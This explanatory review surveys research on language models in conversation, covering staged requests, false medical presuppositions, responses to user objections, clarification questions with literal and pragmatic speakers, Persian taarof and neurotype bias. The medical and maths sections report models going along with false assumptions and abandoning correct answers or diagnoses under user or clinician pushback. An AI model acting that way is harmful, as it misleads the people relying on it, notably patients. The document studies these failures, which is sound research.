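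In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) found smaller losses with a different design. Their simulated users added details twice, revised details twice and switched tasks twice before arriving at the original request. GPT-5.5 fell from 99% to 80.5% on maths, from 80% to 71% on database queries and from 86% to 80% on a set of 50 software repair tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 98% to 82% on maths, from 75% to 72% on database queries and from 86% to 84% on software repair. Because these conversations mix incomplete requests with changes of mind, we can't tell how much each contributed to the losses. The results do show that capable models don't necessarily lose half their accuracy when a request arrives in stages.

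### How real users differ

Laban and colleagues think their experiments probably underestimate how often models get lost with real users, because the simulated user always eventually reveals the whole request, never gives up and never misunderstands a term.

Real users may also make the task easier than simulated users who state each detail only once, because real users repeat themselves. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that a third of the messages in its human conversations only repeated information the user had already given. Repetition helped models in the split-request experiments.

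Many people never supply the whole request. In a study by Chang and colleagues, cited by Laban and colleagues, people who tried to convey complete instructions through a chat window revealed everything only 34% of the time. A model that perfectly combines the details it was given can still get such a request wrong unless it guesses the missing ones or asks for them.

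## What do language models do when the user is mistaken or corrects them?

A request can be complete and still rest on a false assumption. Suppose the visitor's friend thinks the visitor is leaving tomorrow and asks a chatbot what they should do on his last evening. The chatbot cannot know that he is staying another week. But if someone finds a small lump under their arm and asks for the best treatments for lymphoma, a model with medical knowledge can recognize that the question assumes an unlikely diagnosis. It can correct the assumption or just list the treatments. Other mistakes appear only when the user objects to an answer, and the model then has to work out whether the user is right.

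### Questions that rest on a false assumption

Listeners usually accommodate a presupposition that is new to them, as Bob does when Alice mentions her sister. Language models tend to do this even when the presupposition is absurd. Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025), in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, put blatantly false claims after words such as "regret", which presuppose that what follows is true. The models they tested had trouble rejecting these claims.

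Patients' mistakes are usually less obvious. Doctors often respond by correcting the assumption and answering a different question from the one the patient asked. Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *MedRedFlag*, collected examples from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer patients. They used GPT-5 to process 33,090 pairs of questions and answers in four steps:

1. Summarise the patient's question in one sentence.
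2. Summarise the question that the clinician's reply actually answers.
3. Flag the pair if the two questions differ substantially.
4. List the assumptions that the clinician rejected or corrected.

Further filtering left 1,103 questions. A physician checked 300 flagged pairs and found seven mistakes. The same physician found one missed case among 60 unflagged pairs. At that rate, the method would have missed about 500 cases in the whole collection.

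The researchers gave 100 of the questions to five models. GPT-5 then judged whether each answer corrected at least one false assumption, and whether it still answered the original question as if the assumptions were true. For the second judgement, physicians wrote a separate criterion for each question. Physicians agreed with 93% of the GPT-5 labels they checked. The last column of the table shows the results when the models were given a list of the false assumptions along with the question.

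| Model | Corrected a false assumption | Answered as if it were true | Answered as if it were true, despite the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% | 33% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 72% | 80% | 49% |
| MedGemma-27B | 71% | 74% | 40% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50% | 74% | 39% |

The first two columns overlap because at least 61% of GPT-5's answers corrected a false assumption and also answered as if it were true. In one example, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin had a red, injured toe and asked how to take out a splinter. GPT-5 warned her not to try it herself if the toe was red, then explained how to do it. Physicians read ten of GPT-5's answers that contained a correction and found that in three of them, the correction took up 5% of the text or less.

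Bob, who knows there is water in the martini glass, can accept Alice's description for the sake of conversation because nothing depends on whether it is true. The models also went along with mistaken assumptions, but these mattered a great deal. Even when given the list, they answered in a third or more of cases as if the assumptions were true, so failing to notice the mistake cannot be the whole problem. Sambara and colleagues suspect that training models to be helpful teaches them to answer the question asked.

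Every question in this test needed correcting, so a model that challenged everything would have done well. *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also tested questions that needed no correction. For the questions that did, the researchers had a language model write questions a cancer patient might ask, with subtle false presuppositions, and instructed it to make them hard for models. On the final 585 questions, no model corrected the presupposition more than 43% of the time. A better prompt raised this to 80%, but the model then also found false presuppositions in 41% of questions that had none.

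If 20 of every 100 questions rested on a false assumption, a model with those rates would rightly challenge 16 of them and wrongly challenge about 33 of the other 80. The true proportion of such questions is hard to know, but it may be close to 20%. In *What Patients Really Ask*, Xiong, Jia and colleagues collected questions that people commonly ask Google about the 200 most prescribed drugs in the United States, and nearly a quarter contained a false assumption or implied a dangerous intention.

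### False assumptions over several turns

Patients may also bring up a mistaken belief later in a conversation, or stick to one after a doctor corrects it. *ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) collects 2,437 threads from r/AskDocs, containing 8,204 questions. In each thread, the patient asked at least two follow-up questions, and verified medical professionals answered all of them.

The researchers tested five models by giving them the patients' messages one at a time, with each model's own earlier answers in between. In a second paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models on Misconceptions in Multi-Turn Medical Conversations* (July 2026), another language model used a rubric to judge whether each answer identified and corrected the patient's misconception. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku corrected about 85% of false presuppositions in opening questions, but only about 50% within two follow-ups.

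To find out why, Munnangi and Savage replaced the models' earlier answers with the doctors' answers. They conclude in the July paper that much of the decline came from the models' own errors carrying over, although the models still missed some misconceptions when all the earlier answers were correct.

In their first paper, from March, they used the same replacement and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They scored whole answers from 0 to 100 by how well they matched the doctor's explanation, advice, warnings and level of urgency. The table shows the average scores.

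| Model | Opening question | Second follow-up, after its own answers | Second follow-up, after the doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2 | 59.0 | 50.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.3 | 47.3 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 50.2 | 45.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 42.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | 40.1 | 35.7 |

Correct earlier answers clearly helped only Claude Haiku, and three models did worse with them. The researchers therefore attribute the decline mainly to follow-up questions being harder. But these questions may only be harder to score well on. The judge saw the latest question and the two answers to it, but not the rest of the conversation. A patient might write just "That makes sense", and the doctor might respond by adding a warning. A model that did not include the same warning lost points.

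The two conclusions can both be right because they concern different scores. A model that accepted a false assumption in its first answer may well keep accepting it. Its first answer probably has less effect on whether its next one includes every warning the doctor gave.

Neither test shows what would happen in a live conversation, because the patients were replying to doctors. If a model accepts a false assumption and the next message is "That makes sense", the patient seems to have understood and agreed with the model, but was responding to the doctor. A real user who received the model's answer might have objected.

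### When the user objects

*Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026) tested how models respond to objections, using 2,511 solvable maths problems and 2,600 unsolvable ones. In one unsolvable problem, Faye arranges her pencils and crayons in 16 rows with −6 crayons and −21 pencils in each, and the model has to work out how many crayons she has. A good partner would begin a repair by pointing out that something is wrong with the question.

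An answer to an unsolvable problem counted as correct if the model declined to give a number. A simple program checked whether wrong answers at least mentioned the flaw in the question. It was right only about 75% of the time, so the last column is a rough estimate.

| Model | Solvable problems correct | Unsolvable problems correct | Wrong answers to unsolvable problems that mentioned the trouble |
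|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 41% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 42% | 70% |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 45% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | 95% | 18% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 85% | 40% | 47% |

Claude gave a wrong answer without any warning on about 18% of the unsolvable problems, and DeepSeek did so on about 38%. These figures come from multiplying each model's error rate by the share of its wrong answers that mentioned no trouble. The researchers had told the models to put their final answer in a box, which may have encouraged them to give a number.

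The simulated user then objected to every answer, right or wrong, in three separate versions of the conversation. One objection was "Are you sure?", another named the answer, as in "Are you sure that 12 is correct?", and the third proposed an alternative, "Shouldn't it be 36?" The researchers chose 36 because it was a plausible size for an answer but not the right one for any of the solvable problems. The table gives the range across the three objections.

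| Model | Right answers to solvable problems that stayed right | Wrong answers to solvable problems that it corrected | Wrong answers to unsolvable problems that it corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | about 5–10% | about 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97–100% | about 5–10% | about 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 12–24% | 13–46% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57–69% | 62–70% | 45–52% |
| Mistral 7B | 63–92% | up to 62% | about 20–30% |

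GPT-4o and Phi-4 hardly ever gave up a right answer, but they kept most of their wrong ones. GPT-4o repeated the same wrong answer more than 70% of the time, whichever objection it received. By contrast, DeepSeek corrected most of its errors on solvable problems but abandoned between 31% and 43% of its right answers.

DeepSeek's changes to its answers after an objection did far more harm than good on the solvable problems, because it had few errors to correct. Of every 100 problems, it first got 95 right, then lost about 36 of those on average and corrected about three of its five mistakes. An appendix gives its accuracy after objections as 37%, but the figures in the table imply about 62%, so the exact loss is uncertain. On unsolvable problems, where most of its first answers were wrong, its accuracy rose from 18% to 54%, while GPT-4o's fell from 41% to 40%.

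Lachenmaier and colleagues describe GPT as stubborn and Claude as a second-guesser. The description of Claude fits only the unsolvable problems, since Claude kept 98% of its right answers to the solvable ones. When the user suggested 36 for an unsolvable problem, Claude answered 36 in 43% of cases (1,127 times). It almost never answered 36 after the other two objections. GPT-4o was no more likely to answer 36 when the user suggested it.

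The percentages for errors on solvable problems are less reliable than the others, because the better models made so few of these errors. Claude's percentages come from only about 50 problems. The tests also used models from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers acknowledge that the results for maths may not hold for other subjects.

### How much should an objection count?

A model that can't tell a good objection from a bad one will accept some bad objections or reject some good ones. How much an objection should count depends on how often the model is wrong and how likely users are to object to right and wrong answers. Suppose users object to 60% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. A model with an accuracy of 97%, like GPT-4o on the solvable problems, would receive 1.8 deserved objections (3 × 0.6) and 4.85 undeserved ones (97 × 0.05) for every 100 answers. After an objection, the chance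 that the model had made a mistake would be 1.8 / 6.65, or about 27%. With an accuracy of 41%, as on the unsolvable problems, it would be about 95%.

"Are you sure?" should therefore have much more effect when the model already had reason to doubt its answer. In the experiment, the user objected to every answer, so an objection was no evidence of an error. A model could only check its work again, and GPT-4o and Phi-4 seldom found their mistakes that way.

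Whether a model should give way also depends on what the objection is about. If the visitor's friend tells a chatbot, "I meant Monday next week", she is almost certainly right, because she knows what she meant. But she may well be wrong if she tells it that a sum comes to 36. A model that always gives way, or never does, will therefore handle one of these cases badly.

The maths experiment tested only the second kind. Its user never explained what a question meant or offered a right answer, as the press officer did when she told the engineer that she was asking about roads. Lachenmaier and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Balaraman and colleagues, in which GPT models often failed to use such corrections properly. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, score responses to suggestions more fairly by measuring separately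 whether a model keeps a right answer when someone suggests a wrong one, and whether it switches when someone suggests the right one.

Newer models still give up right answers when users object. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (October 2026) reports conversations in which a patient disputed a diagnosis for three turns, at four graded levels of pushback. All nine models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, became significantly less accurate at every level. When Claude Sonnet 5 changed its leading diagnosis, it did so at the first objection 70.5% of the time. Gemma-3-27B held out longer, having changed 38% of its diagnoses after the first objection and 71% by the third.

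A model's response can also depend on who objects. In *ROUNDS* (November 2026), seven models sometimes replaced a correct diagnosis with a misleading suggestion despite receiving no new clinical evidence. Misleading advice did more damage when it appeared to come from a clinician than from a layperson. Models can reasonably give a clinician's opinion more weight, just as people interpret the same words differently depending on the speaker. But clinicians can be wrong, and a model should have some reason to abandon a correct diagnosis.

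### Dialogos

Dialogos, an older system that gave callers Italian railway timetables by telephone, dealt with objections differently. *On the use of expectations for detecting and repairing human-machine miscommunication* (Danieli, 1996) explains how it used explicit expectations to detect misunderstandings. After each of its turns, the system listed things the caller might say next. Its designers assumed that callers would follow Grice's maxims of Quantity, Quality and Relation.

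In one call, a passenger said she wanted to go to Roma, but the speech recogniser registered "Arona". The call continued in four steps:

1. The system replied, "To Arona. What is your point of departure?"
2. It expected a departure city, but its list also included less likely replies, such as a different destination.
3. The caller said that she was going to Roma. The system treated a new destination at this point as an implied "no".
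4. It returned to her earlier request, replaced Arona with Roma and asked her to confirm it.

Danieli noticed that callers often corrected the system by repeating themselves more loudly, without saying "no". A system that looked only for explicit denials would have missed these corrections.

In the chat experiments, people who received a stranger's messages often interpreted them as relevant. Dialogos also assumed that its partner was cooperative, but it treated an unexpected reply as a sign that something had gone wrong earlier. It could safely accept corrections because callers were correcting it about their own destinations.

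Callers got the timetable they needed in 84% of the 923 calls that Danieli evaluated. She did not compare this rate with that of a version of Dialogos without expectations, so it is unclear how much the expectations helped. The method also depended on the task being narrow. The designers could list nearly everything a caller might say about a train journey, but nobody could do this for a general chatbot.

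### Do people bother to correct a machine?

None of this helps if the user doesn't point out the misunderstanding. In *Co-constructing intersubjectivity with artificial conversational agents*, Corti and Gillespie (2016) had people talk with Cleverbot, an early chatbot. Some read its replies on a screen, while others heard them from a person who repeated the chatbot's words through an earpiece. The researchers told only some participants in each group that the words came from a chatbot. People were less likely to start a repair if they knew this, or if they were using a screen. (According to a London School of Economics summary, having a person present made no difference, which conflicts with the paper's abstract.) Both conditions apply to someone typing to a chatbot today.

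This is a little surprising, since a chatbot can't be embarrassed, and correcting it should be easier than correcting a café server. People may have expected it to do less good. The earlier inequality, p × M > R, assumes that speaking up will solve the problem. If a repair works only with probability q, a person has reason to attempt one when

p × q × M > R

Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that the chatbot has misunderstood her, and a wrong result would create ten times as much work for her as making a correction. She has reason to correct the chatbot only if she thinks the correction has more than a 20% chance of working.

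More recent experiments suggest that people give up when repairs fail. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026), some people at first asked an AI partner clarification questions about the pictures it was describing, but stopped, apparently because they realised that it could not communicate well. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that people and AI made fewer clarifications and repairs when they could not see the same view, and that the number fell over time. This is probably because the AI often failed to clarify when asked, or kept its old assumptions after a correction.

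Users of current chatbots, however, often respond when a conversation runs into trouble. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (November 2026), a study of 250,000 conversations, found that users actively responded in 78.7% of those where friction occurred. In about half, they corrected the model or gave it more information, and in 22% they reworded their request. Of the conversations in which users corrected a factual error, 77% had a productive outcome. People may now have better reason to expect a correction to work than they did with Cleverbot, which often made little sense.

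But these figures cover only conversations with recognisable friction, so they leave out misunderstandings that the user never noticed. Noticing a misunderstanding also takes effort. Participants in *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) found it demanding and tiring to guess from a robot's ambiguous responses whether it had understood them.

Developers therefore can't rely on users to object to every wrong assumption, and whether users object may depend on how the system presents the assumption. In another call to Dialogos, the caller was leaving from the main station in Pisa, but the system registered the airport. It said, "From Pisa Aeroporto. Where are you going to?" and the caller answered, "To Firenze." The caller corrected the station only when the system asked directly, "From Pisa Aeroporto to Firenze?"

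## Do language models adjust to a partner with a different way of speaking?

When a user corrects a chatbot, the correction is also evidence about how that user talks. Suppose one user has twice explained that "Monday" meant the Monday of the following week. The next time this user mentions a day, the chatbot should ask which week they mean. If most other users mean the nearest Monday, asking them would waste their time. To serve both kinds of user well, the chatbot has to track how much it can safely infer from each person's words.

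### How people adjust to a speaker

In *Beliefs About the Speaker’s Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, Mayn, Loy and Demberg tested whether people read less into a message when they doubt that the sender thought it through. Participants saw three coloured shapes and a message that supposedly came from either an adult or a four-year-old. In one display, two of the shapes, a square and a triangle, were red, and the message was "red". The sender could have said "triangle" but had no way to say "square". A careful sender who meant the triangle would have said "triangle", so "red" probably means the square. Participants divided 100 points among the shapes according to how likely they thought the sender was to mean each one.

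The shape that this reasoning favours averaged 70.8 points when the sender was an adult and 57.3 when the sender was a child. The children had supposedly been writing to an alien, which could also have affected how people read their messages. The researchers therefore removed the alien, added photographs of a child and repeated the experiment with 160 people. The difference was smaller, at 70.7 points against 62.2. A version with neither the alien nor the photographs produced no clear difference, so just being told a speaker's age may not be enough to change how people interpret what the speaker says.

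The researchers extended the Rational Speech Act model to describe such beliefs. Let λ be the probability, in the listener's view, that the sender always picks the most informative message. Otherwise, the sender picks any true message at random. A sender who means the square has to say "red". One who means the triangle says "red" only when choosing at random, and then only half the time, which gives a probability of (1 − λ)/2. If both shapes were equally likely to begin with, then

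P(square | "red") = 1 / (1 + (1 − λ)/2) = 2 / (3 − λ)

A listener should be certain of the square if they fully trust the sender's reasoning (λ = 1), and should still give it a probability of 2/3, or about 67 points, if they don't trust it at all (λ = 0). Participants gave the square fewer points than that on average when the sender was a child, so no belief about the child can explain the result by itself. Many participants gave each red shape about 50 points, as if they had not considered what else the sender could have said, and this was more common when the sender was a child. Mayn and her colleagues suspect that people reason less deeply when they expect less of the speaker.

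Participants who did think about the child's ability could still get the odds wrong. Some seemed to give the triangle 25 points because there was a 25% chance that the child had gone by colour alone. With λ = 0.75, the formula gives the triangle only 11, because even a child who picks at random will often mean the square.

In *The Dynamics of Pragmatics*, Mayn (2026) describes a similar experiment with ChatGPT as the sender. When asked directly, participants rated ChatGPT's ability to communicate very highly, yet they interpreted its messages more literally than messages from an adult. People's stated opinion of a speaker can therefore be inconsistent with how they interpret that speaker's messages.

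In all these experiments, the researchers told participants who the sender was. In *Listeners Adapt to Speakers’ Pragmatic Competence*, Naszádi, Mayn and colleagues instead left 96 participants to work this out. Each person played the game with a pragmatic speaker and with a literal speaker who picked true messages at random. After every choice, participants saw which shape their partner had meant. Their confidence in ambiguous messages rose as they played with the pragmatic speaker and fell as they played with the literal one, while their confidence in clear messages did not change in this way.

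They mostly kept choosing the same shapes with both partners. This was sensible, because the usual inference was still right for two thirds of the literal speaker's ambiguous messages. Lower confidence would have been useful if they could have asked a question. However, Mayn reports that some people treated both partners alike, and that others applied what they had learned about one partner to the next.

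### Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa

In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) gave language models a test of this kind, using a task that people had already done. A speaker describes a structure, and the model builds it by listing the colour and position of each block on a grid. In one instruction, the speaker asks for three blue blocks in front of some existing ones, then for "two blocks to the left of the tower you just built". The speaker doesn't give the colour of the last two blocks, but most people would make them blue. Other instructions leave out the height of a stack, and people usually copy the height of the previous stack.

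Pragmatic Pia leaves out a colour or number only when the usual inference gives the right answer. Literal Lisa also leaves it out when she wants something else, so a builder can rely only on what she says. Each gives 20 instructions, 8 complete and 12 incomplete. The usual inference is right for all 12 of Pia's incomplete instructions but for only 4 of Lisa's. The prompts don't explain this difference, so the builder has to work it out from feedback after each structure.

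In the first version of the test, the models rated their confidence in each structure from 1 to 4. The researchers ran 30 sessions each with GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They picked these models partly because their confidence fell when an instruction was incomplete. In a pilot, Llama-3-70B and Grok-4.1 built about as accurately but gave top confidence ratings throughout. The results from the three chosen models may therefore overstate how sensitive language models are in general.

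When the instructions were complete, all three built more than 95% of structures correctly and were almost fully confident, whoever was speaking. The table shows how they handled incomplete instructions. The confidence figures are estimates from the researchers' regression.

| Model | Confidence with Pia | Confidence with Lisa | Made the usual inference with Pia | Made the usual inference with Lisa |
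|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3.36 | 2.75 | 98% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.92 | 2.62 | 89% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.35 | 3.25 | 92% | 92% |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini correctly became less certain about what Lisa had left out while still relying on what she said. People made this distinction more sharply than any of the models. Both models also began to try other colours and heights with Lisa, although they had no information about which ones she wanted. Gemini remained cautious when it moved from Lisa to Pia, which few people did. Claude responded to the two speakers in almost the same way.

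### When is a question worth its cost?

In the second version, called Build What I Mean, the models could ask one question about each structure instead of rating their confidence. GPT-4o-mini answered for the speaker, always briefly and correctly. The models earned 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one and lost 5 for asking a question. The researchers added the penalty for questions because the models asked about almost every incomplete instruction in a pilot without it.

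Suppose a builder has a probability p of guessing the missing detail correctly. A guess then earns 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 points on average. A builder who asks can get the structure right for 10 − 5 = 5 points. Asking is the better choice when

20p − 10 < 5, or p < 0.75

With Pia, the usual inference always works, so p is 1 and the builder has no reason to ask. With Lisa, it works for 4 instructions out of 12, so p is 1/3. Guessing then loses 3.3 points on average, while asking gains 5. The table compares three strategies for a builder who makes no other mistakes.

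| Strategy | Points with Pia | Points with Lisa | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask, and always make the usual inference | 200 | 40 | 240 |
| Ask about every incomplete instruction | 140 | 140 | 280 |
| Ask only Lisa about her incomplete instructions | 200 | 140 | 340 |

The best total assumes the builder knows what Lisa is like from the start. But a builder who got two of her structures wrong before starting to ask would still score 310, so there is plenty of room to learn from experience.

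None of the models came close. The last column of the next table is calculated from the other figures, over 40 structures.

| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Structures correct | Approximate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% | 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% | 225 |

All three models scored below the 240 points available to a builder who never asks anything. GPT-5.1 almost never asked, even though its guesses about Lisa's instructions kept turning out wrong. Gemini asked about nearly every incomplete instruction and lost almost 60 points by asking Pia questions it didn't need to ask. Claude was more selective, but it asked Lisa only one more question than it asked Pia.

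Gemini received the missing detail for nearly every incomplete instruction but still built about 6 of the 40 structures wrongly. Without those errors, it would have scored about 281. The accuracy figures therefore reflect both how well a model places blocks and how well it understands the speaker. The models asked 168 questions in all, which at these averages means only about four sessions per model, so Claude's extra question to Lisa could easily be chance.

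The models usually identified what information was missing. All but four of their 168 questions were about position-free details that the speaker had left out, such as a colour or a number. However, the models did not adapt their approach to who was speaking.

### Noticing a difference without acting on it

Bila and colleagues conclude that models can detect an unreliable speaker when they rate their confidence, but don't use that information when they decide whether to ask a question. The clearest case is GPT-5.1, which was much less confident with Lisa than with Pia but asked Lisa no questions. The conclusion fits Claude less well, because its confidence and its questions hardly differed between the two speakers.

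A rating from 1 to 4 is also not a probability. If GPT-5.1's average of 2.75 with Lisa meant that it believed it was right more than 75% of the time, guessing would have been consistent with that belief, and the problem would be overconfidence. But confidence doesn't explain the differences between models, because GPT-5.1 and Claude were equally confident about Pia's incomplete instructions, yet Claude asked about most of them and GPT-5.1 asked about almost none. The ratings also came from separate sessions, where being asked for a rating after every structure may have prompted the models to consider their doubts.

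The models' descriptions of the speakers suggest another explanation. At the end of a session, all three described Pia as easier to follow, but they also described Lisa as leaving out more information. Both speakers actually left out the same amount and differed only in how reliable the usual inference was. A model that attributes the difficulty to how often Lisa leaves things out has no reason to treat one of her omissions differently from one of Pia's.

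People seem to have asked more selectively, though the comparison is loose. Participants in the original block task could type questions, and half did so at least once. That half asked questions about 37.1% of Lisa's instructions and 27.5% of Pia's. Including the participants who never asked lowers the rates to about 19% and 14%. Questions carried no penalty but were never answered, so participants could not learn whether asking helped. Many people behaved like GPT-5.1, although asking really was useless for them.

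The task is also artificial because each instruction is only a sentence or two and every question carries the same penalty. In ordinary conversation, the downside of asking also depends on the partner, because some people find questions helpful and others find them tiresome.

### When an offer is a ritual

Pia and Lisa differ as individuals, and a builder can learn about them only by working with them. Whole communities share other differences, so a model could learn about those in training. One example is taarof, a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people make offers they expect others to refuse, and refuse offers they expect others to repeat. At the end of a ride, an Iranian taxi driver might say, "Be my guest this time," and expect the passenger to insist on paying. A passenger who thanks him and gets out has understood his words but not that the offer was a formality.

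*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 450 role-play scenarios set in Iran. Taarof was the expected response in 70% of them and would have been out of place in the other 30%. For example, when an employee offers the boss a traditional tea from the employee's own culture, a refusal could seem disrespectful. The researchers took the expected behaviour from academic and cultural sources, and five native speakers reviewed it. GPT-4 judged whether each reply met the expectation, and agreed with human judgements on 94% of a sample of 50.

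Three groups of 11 people each answered 30 of the scenarios. Heritage speakers have a family connection to the language but typically grew up elsewhere.

| Who replied | Correct when taarof was expected | Correct when taarof was out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| The five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

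The models did about as well as people with no background in Persian culture. A standard classifier rated 84.5% of the replies from Llama 3, a small open model, as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% of them met Persian expectations. The models typically failed by accepting an offer at once or by thanking someone for a compliment instead of playing it down.

Taking taarof literally can also cause offence. In one scenario, a host who has already offered chocolate several times insists, "I won't take no for an answer." A polite guest is supposed to accept a piece, even if they don't intend to eat it. One non-Iranian participant replied, "Excuse me? I said no!"

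The models' English replies understated their ability to follow taarof. When the researchers translated the scenarios into Persian, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, GPT-4o's by 33 points and Claude 3.5 Haiku's by 25. The English scenarios had stated that the conversation took place in Iran, but removing that statement made little difference to the three larger models. The conventions the models followed seem to have depended mainly on the language of the prompt. An Iranian who writes to a chatbot in English may therefore get replies that follow another culture's etiquette, even after saying that the conversation is in Iran.

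Correct replies did not always come from understanding taarof. GPT-4o met the expectation in 43.6% of cases when the user was a woman and 30.9% when the user was a man, although the norms in these scenarios were the same for both. In one reply, it insisted on paying for dinner because that was customary for men, although the researchers had never told it that it was playing a man.

Gohari Sadr and colleagues trained Llama 3 on pairs of suitable and unsuitable replies, and its accuracy on new scenarios that called for taarof rose from 37.2% to 79.5%. Its accuracy on scenarios where taarof was out of place also rose slightly, from 63.0% to 70.4%. The test had only about 27 such scenarios, so that rise amounts to two more correct replies, but it is still some evidence that the model had not simply learned to use taarof everywhere.

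The benchmark treats one response as right for each scenario, but even native speakers gave that response only about four times in five. It also stops after one reply, whereas taarof usually takes several turns. A passenger who is unsure whether a driver means his offer can insist once on paying and see how the driver responds, so the ritual is also a way to find out what the other person wants.

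### Who needs to improve?

A model can also impose one way of speaking when it judges other people's conversations. When users ask a chatbot to interpret a message or settle a quarrel, its answer may depend on whose conventions it treats as normal.

For *Investigating Normative Bias in AI-mediated Cross-neurotype Communication*, Haroon, Haroon and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 300 short exchanges in which the second speaker was direct or literal, a style common among autistic people. Three autistic people, one of whom co-wrote the paper, revised the exchanges. In one, somebody asks whether a friend checked if there were any tickets left, and the friend answers, "Yes, I checked." In another, someone says that a man's words cut like a knife, and the reply is "Is anyone bleeding?" In a third, a person thinking of taking up photography is told that their painting phase didn't last.

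The researchers then asked GPT-4o which speaker, if any, needed to improve their communication. They varied whether the prompt mentioned that one speaker was autistic, asked for a "neurodiversity-informed stance" (one that treats autism as a difference rather than a defect), or did both. The table shows how often the model picked only the direct or literal speaker.

| What the prompt added | Indirect question | Figure of speech | Blunt remark |
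|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 76% | 77% |
| One speaker is autistic | 46% | 44% | 70% |
| Take a neurodiversity-informed stance | 37% | 9% | 60% |
| Both | 12% | 1% | 53% |

The model picked the other speaker alone in at most 2% of cases. Without added context, it described literal replies as showing a failure to understand or a lack of empathy. It almost never suggested that the first speaker could have asked how many tickets were left. Even when told that one speaker was autistic, it sometimes described the short reply as a problem because an autistic listener would need more detail.

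The study's design may explain part of this pattern. The literal speaker always spoke second, and a misunderstanding often becomes visible only in a reply, so the model may have blamed whoever spoke last. The researchers did not swap the order or ask people to judge the same exchanges. Some of the blunt remarks would discourage almost anyone, so the model could criticise them without being biased against autistic people. The results for indirect questions and figures of speech are stronger evidence of bias, because the second speaker did nothing unkind in those exchanges.

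The added context made the model more tolerant, but not necessarily better at resolving misunderstandings. With both additions, it answered "Neither" in 86% of the cases with indirect questions, yet the person who asked about the tickets still doesn't know whether there are any. Under the double empathy view, both partners contribute to the difficulty, so "Both" would often be a reasonable answer, but the model hardly ever gave it. An instruction to take a neurodiversity-informed stance also hints at the answer the user wants, so the model may have been following the hint.

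In a second experiment, the researchers had GPT-4o write 50 conversations about conflicts between couples, then choose one partner in each to be autistic and rewrite the conversation to fit. The model often made the autistic partner logical but rigid, slow to see why the other was hurt and quick to apologise, while the other partner was flexible and open to help. In one case, it explained a broken laptop as the autistic partner's reaction to overwhelming feelings. The researchers don't report how often each theme occurred, and their instruction invited the model to make autism visible. Still, the themes suggest what a chatbot might say when a user asks it to explain an autistic partner's behaviour.

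GPT-4o was also tested in the taarof study, where the models often mistakenly took ritual words at face value. In the exchanges above, however, GPT-4o criticised the speaker who took words at face value. Both results make sense if GPT-4o defaults to the conventions of non-autistic English speakers outside Iran, who treat a driver's offer as sincere and a question about checking for tickets as a request for information. A general preference for literal or indirect speech cannot explain both. English-language training data is a plausible source of this default, though neither study tested this.

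In both studies, changing the prompt moved the model away from the default, but somebody had to know that the change was needed. A user may not realise that their style is unusual, and an autistic person may not want to disclose a diagnosis just to get a fair reading of a message. In Build What I Mean, speakers do not have to explain their style because the builder can learn about each of them from feedback, but the models made little use of that feedback when deciding whether to ask a question.

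### Practising with a literal partner

*NeuroBridge* (Haroon, Toumanios and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that trains non-autistic users to adjust to their conversation partner, rather than asking a model to adjust to the user. The user chats about a topic of their choice with a direct, literal character that runs mainly on GPT-4o. The researchers left autism out of the prompts to avoid triggering the model's stereotypes, and gave the model examples of the replies they wanted.

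One participant's question was how to speed up a vision model on a small device. The conversation then went through four steps:

1. The system offered three versions of the question, including "Is there a way to speed up a vision model on an embedded device?" and "What methods can be used" for the same purpose.
2. The user chose the version with "Is there a way", which a literal listener could answer with just "yes".
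3. The character asked whether the user wanted to know if it was possible or wanted specific methods.
4. The system explained the two readings and suggested the clearer version.

An advisory board of three autistic students proposed the third step. They recommended that the character ask which meaning the user intended instead of assuming one, because they dealt with uncertainty this way themselves. Other parts of the simulation covered figures of speech, ambiguous emojis and replies that might seem blunt.

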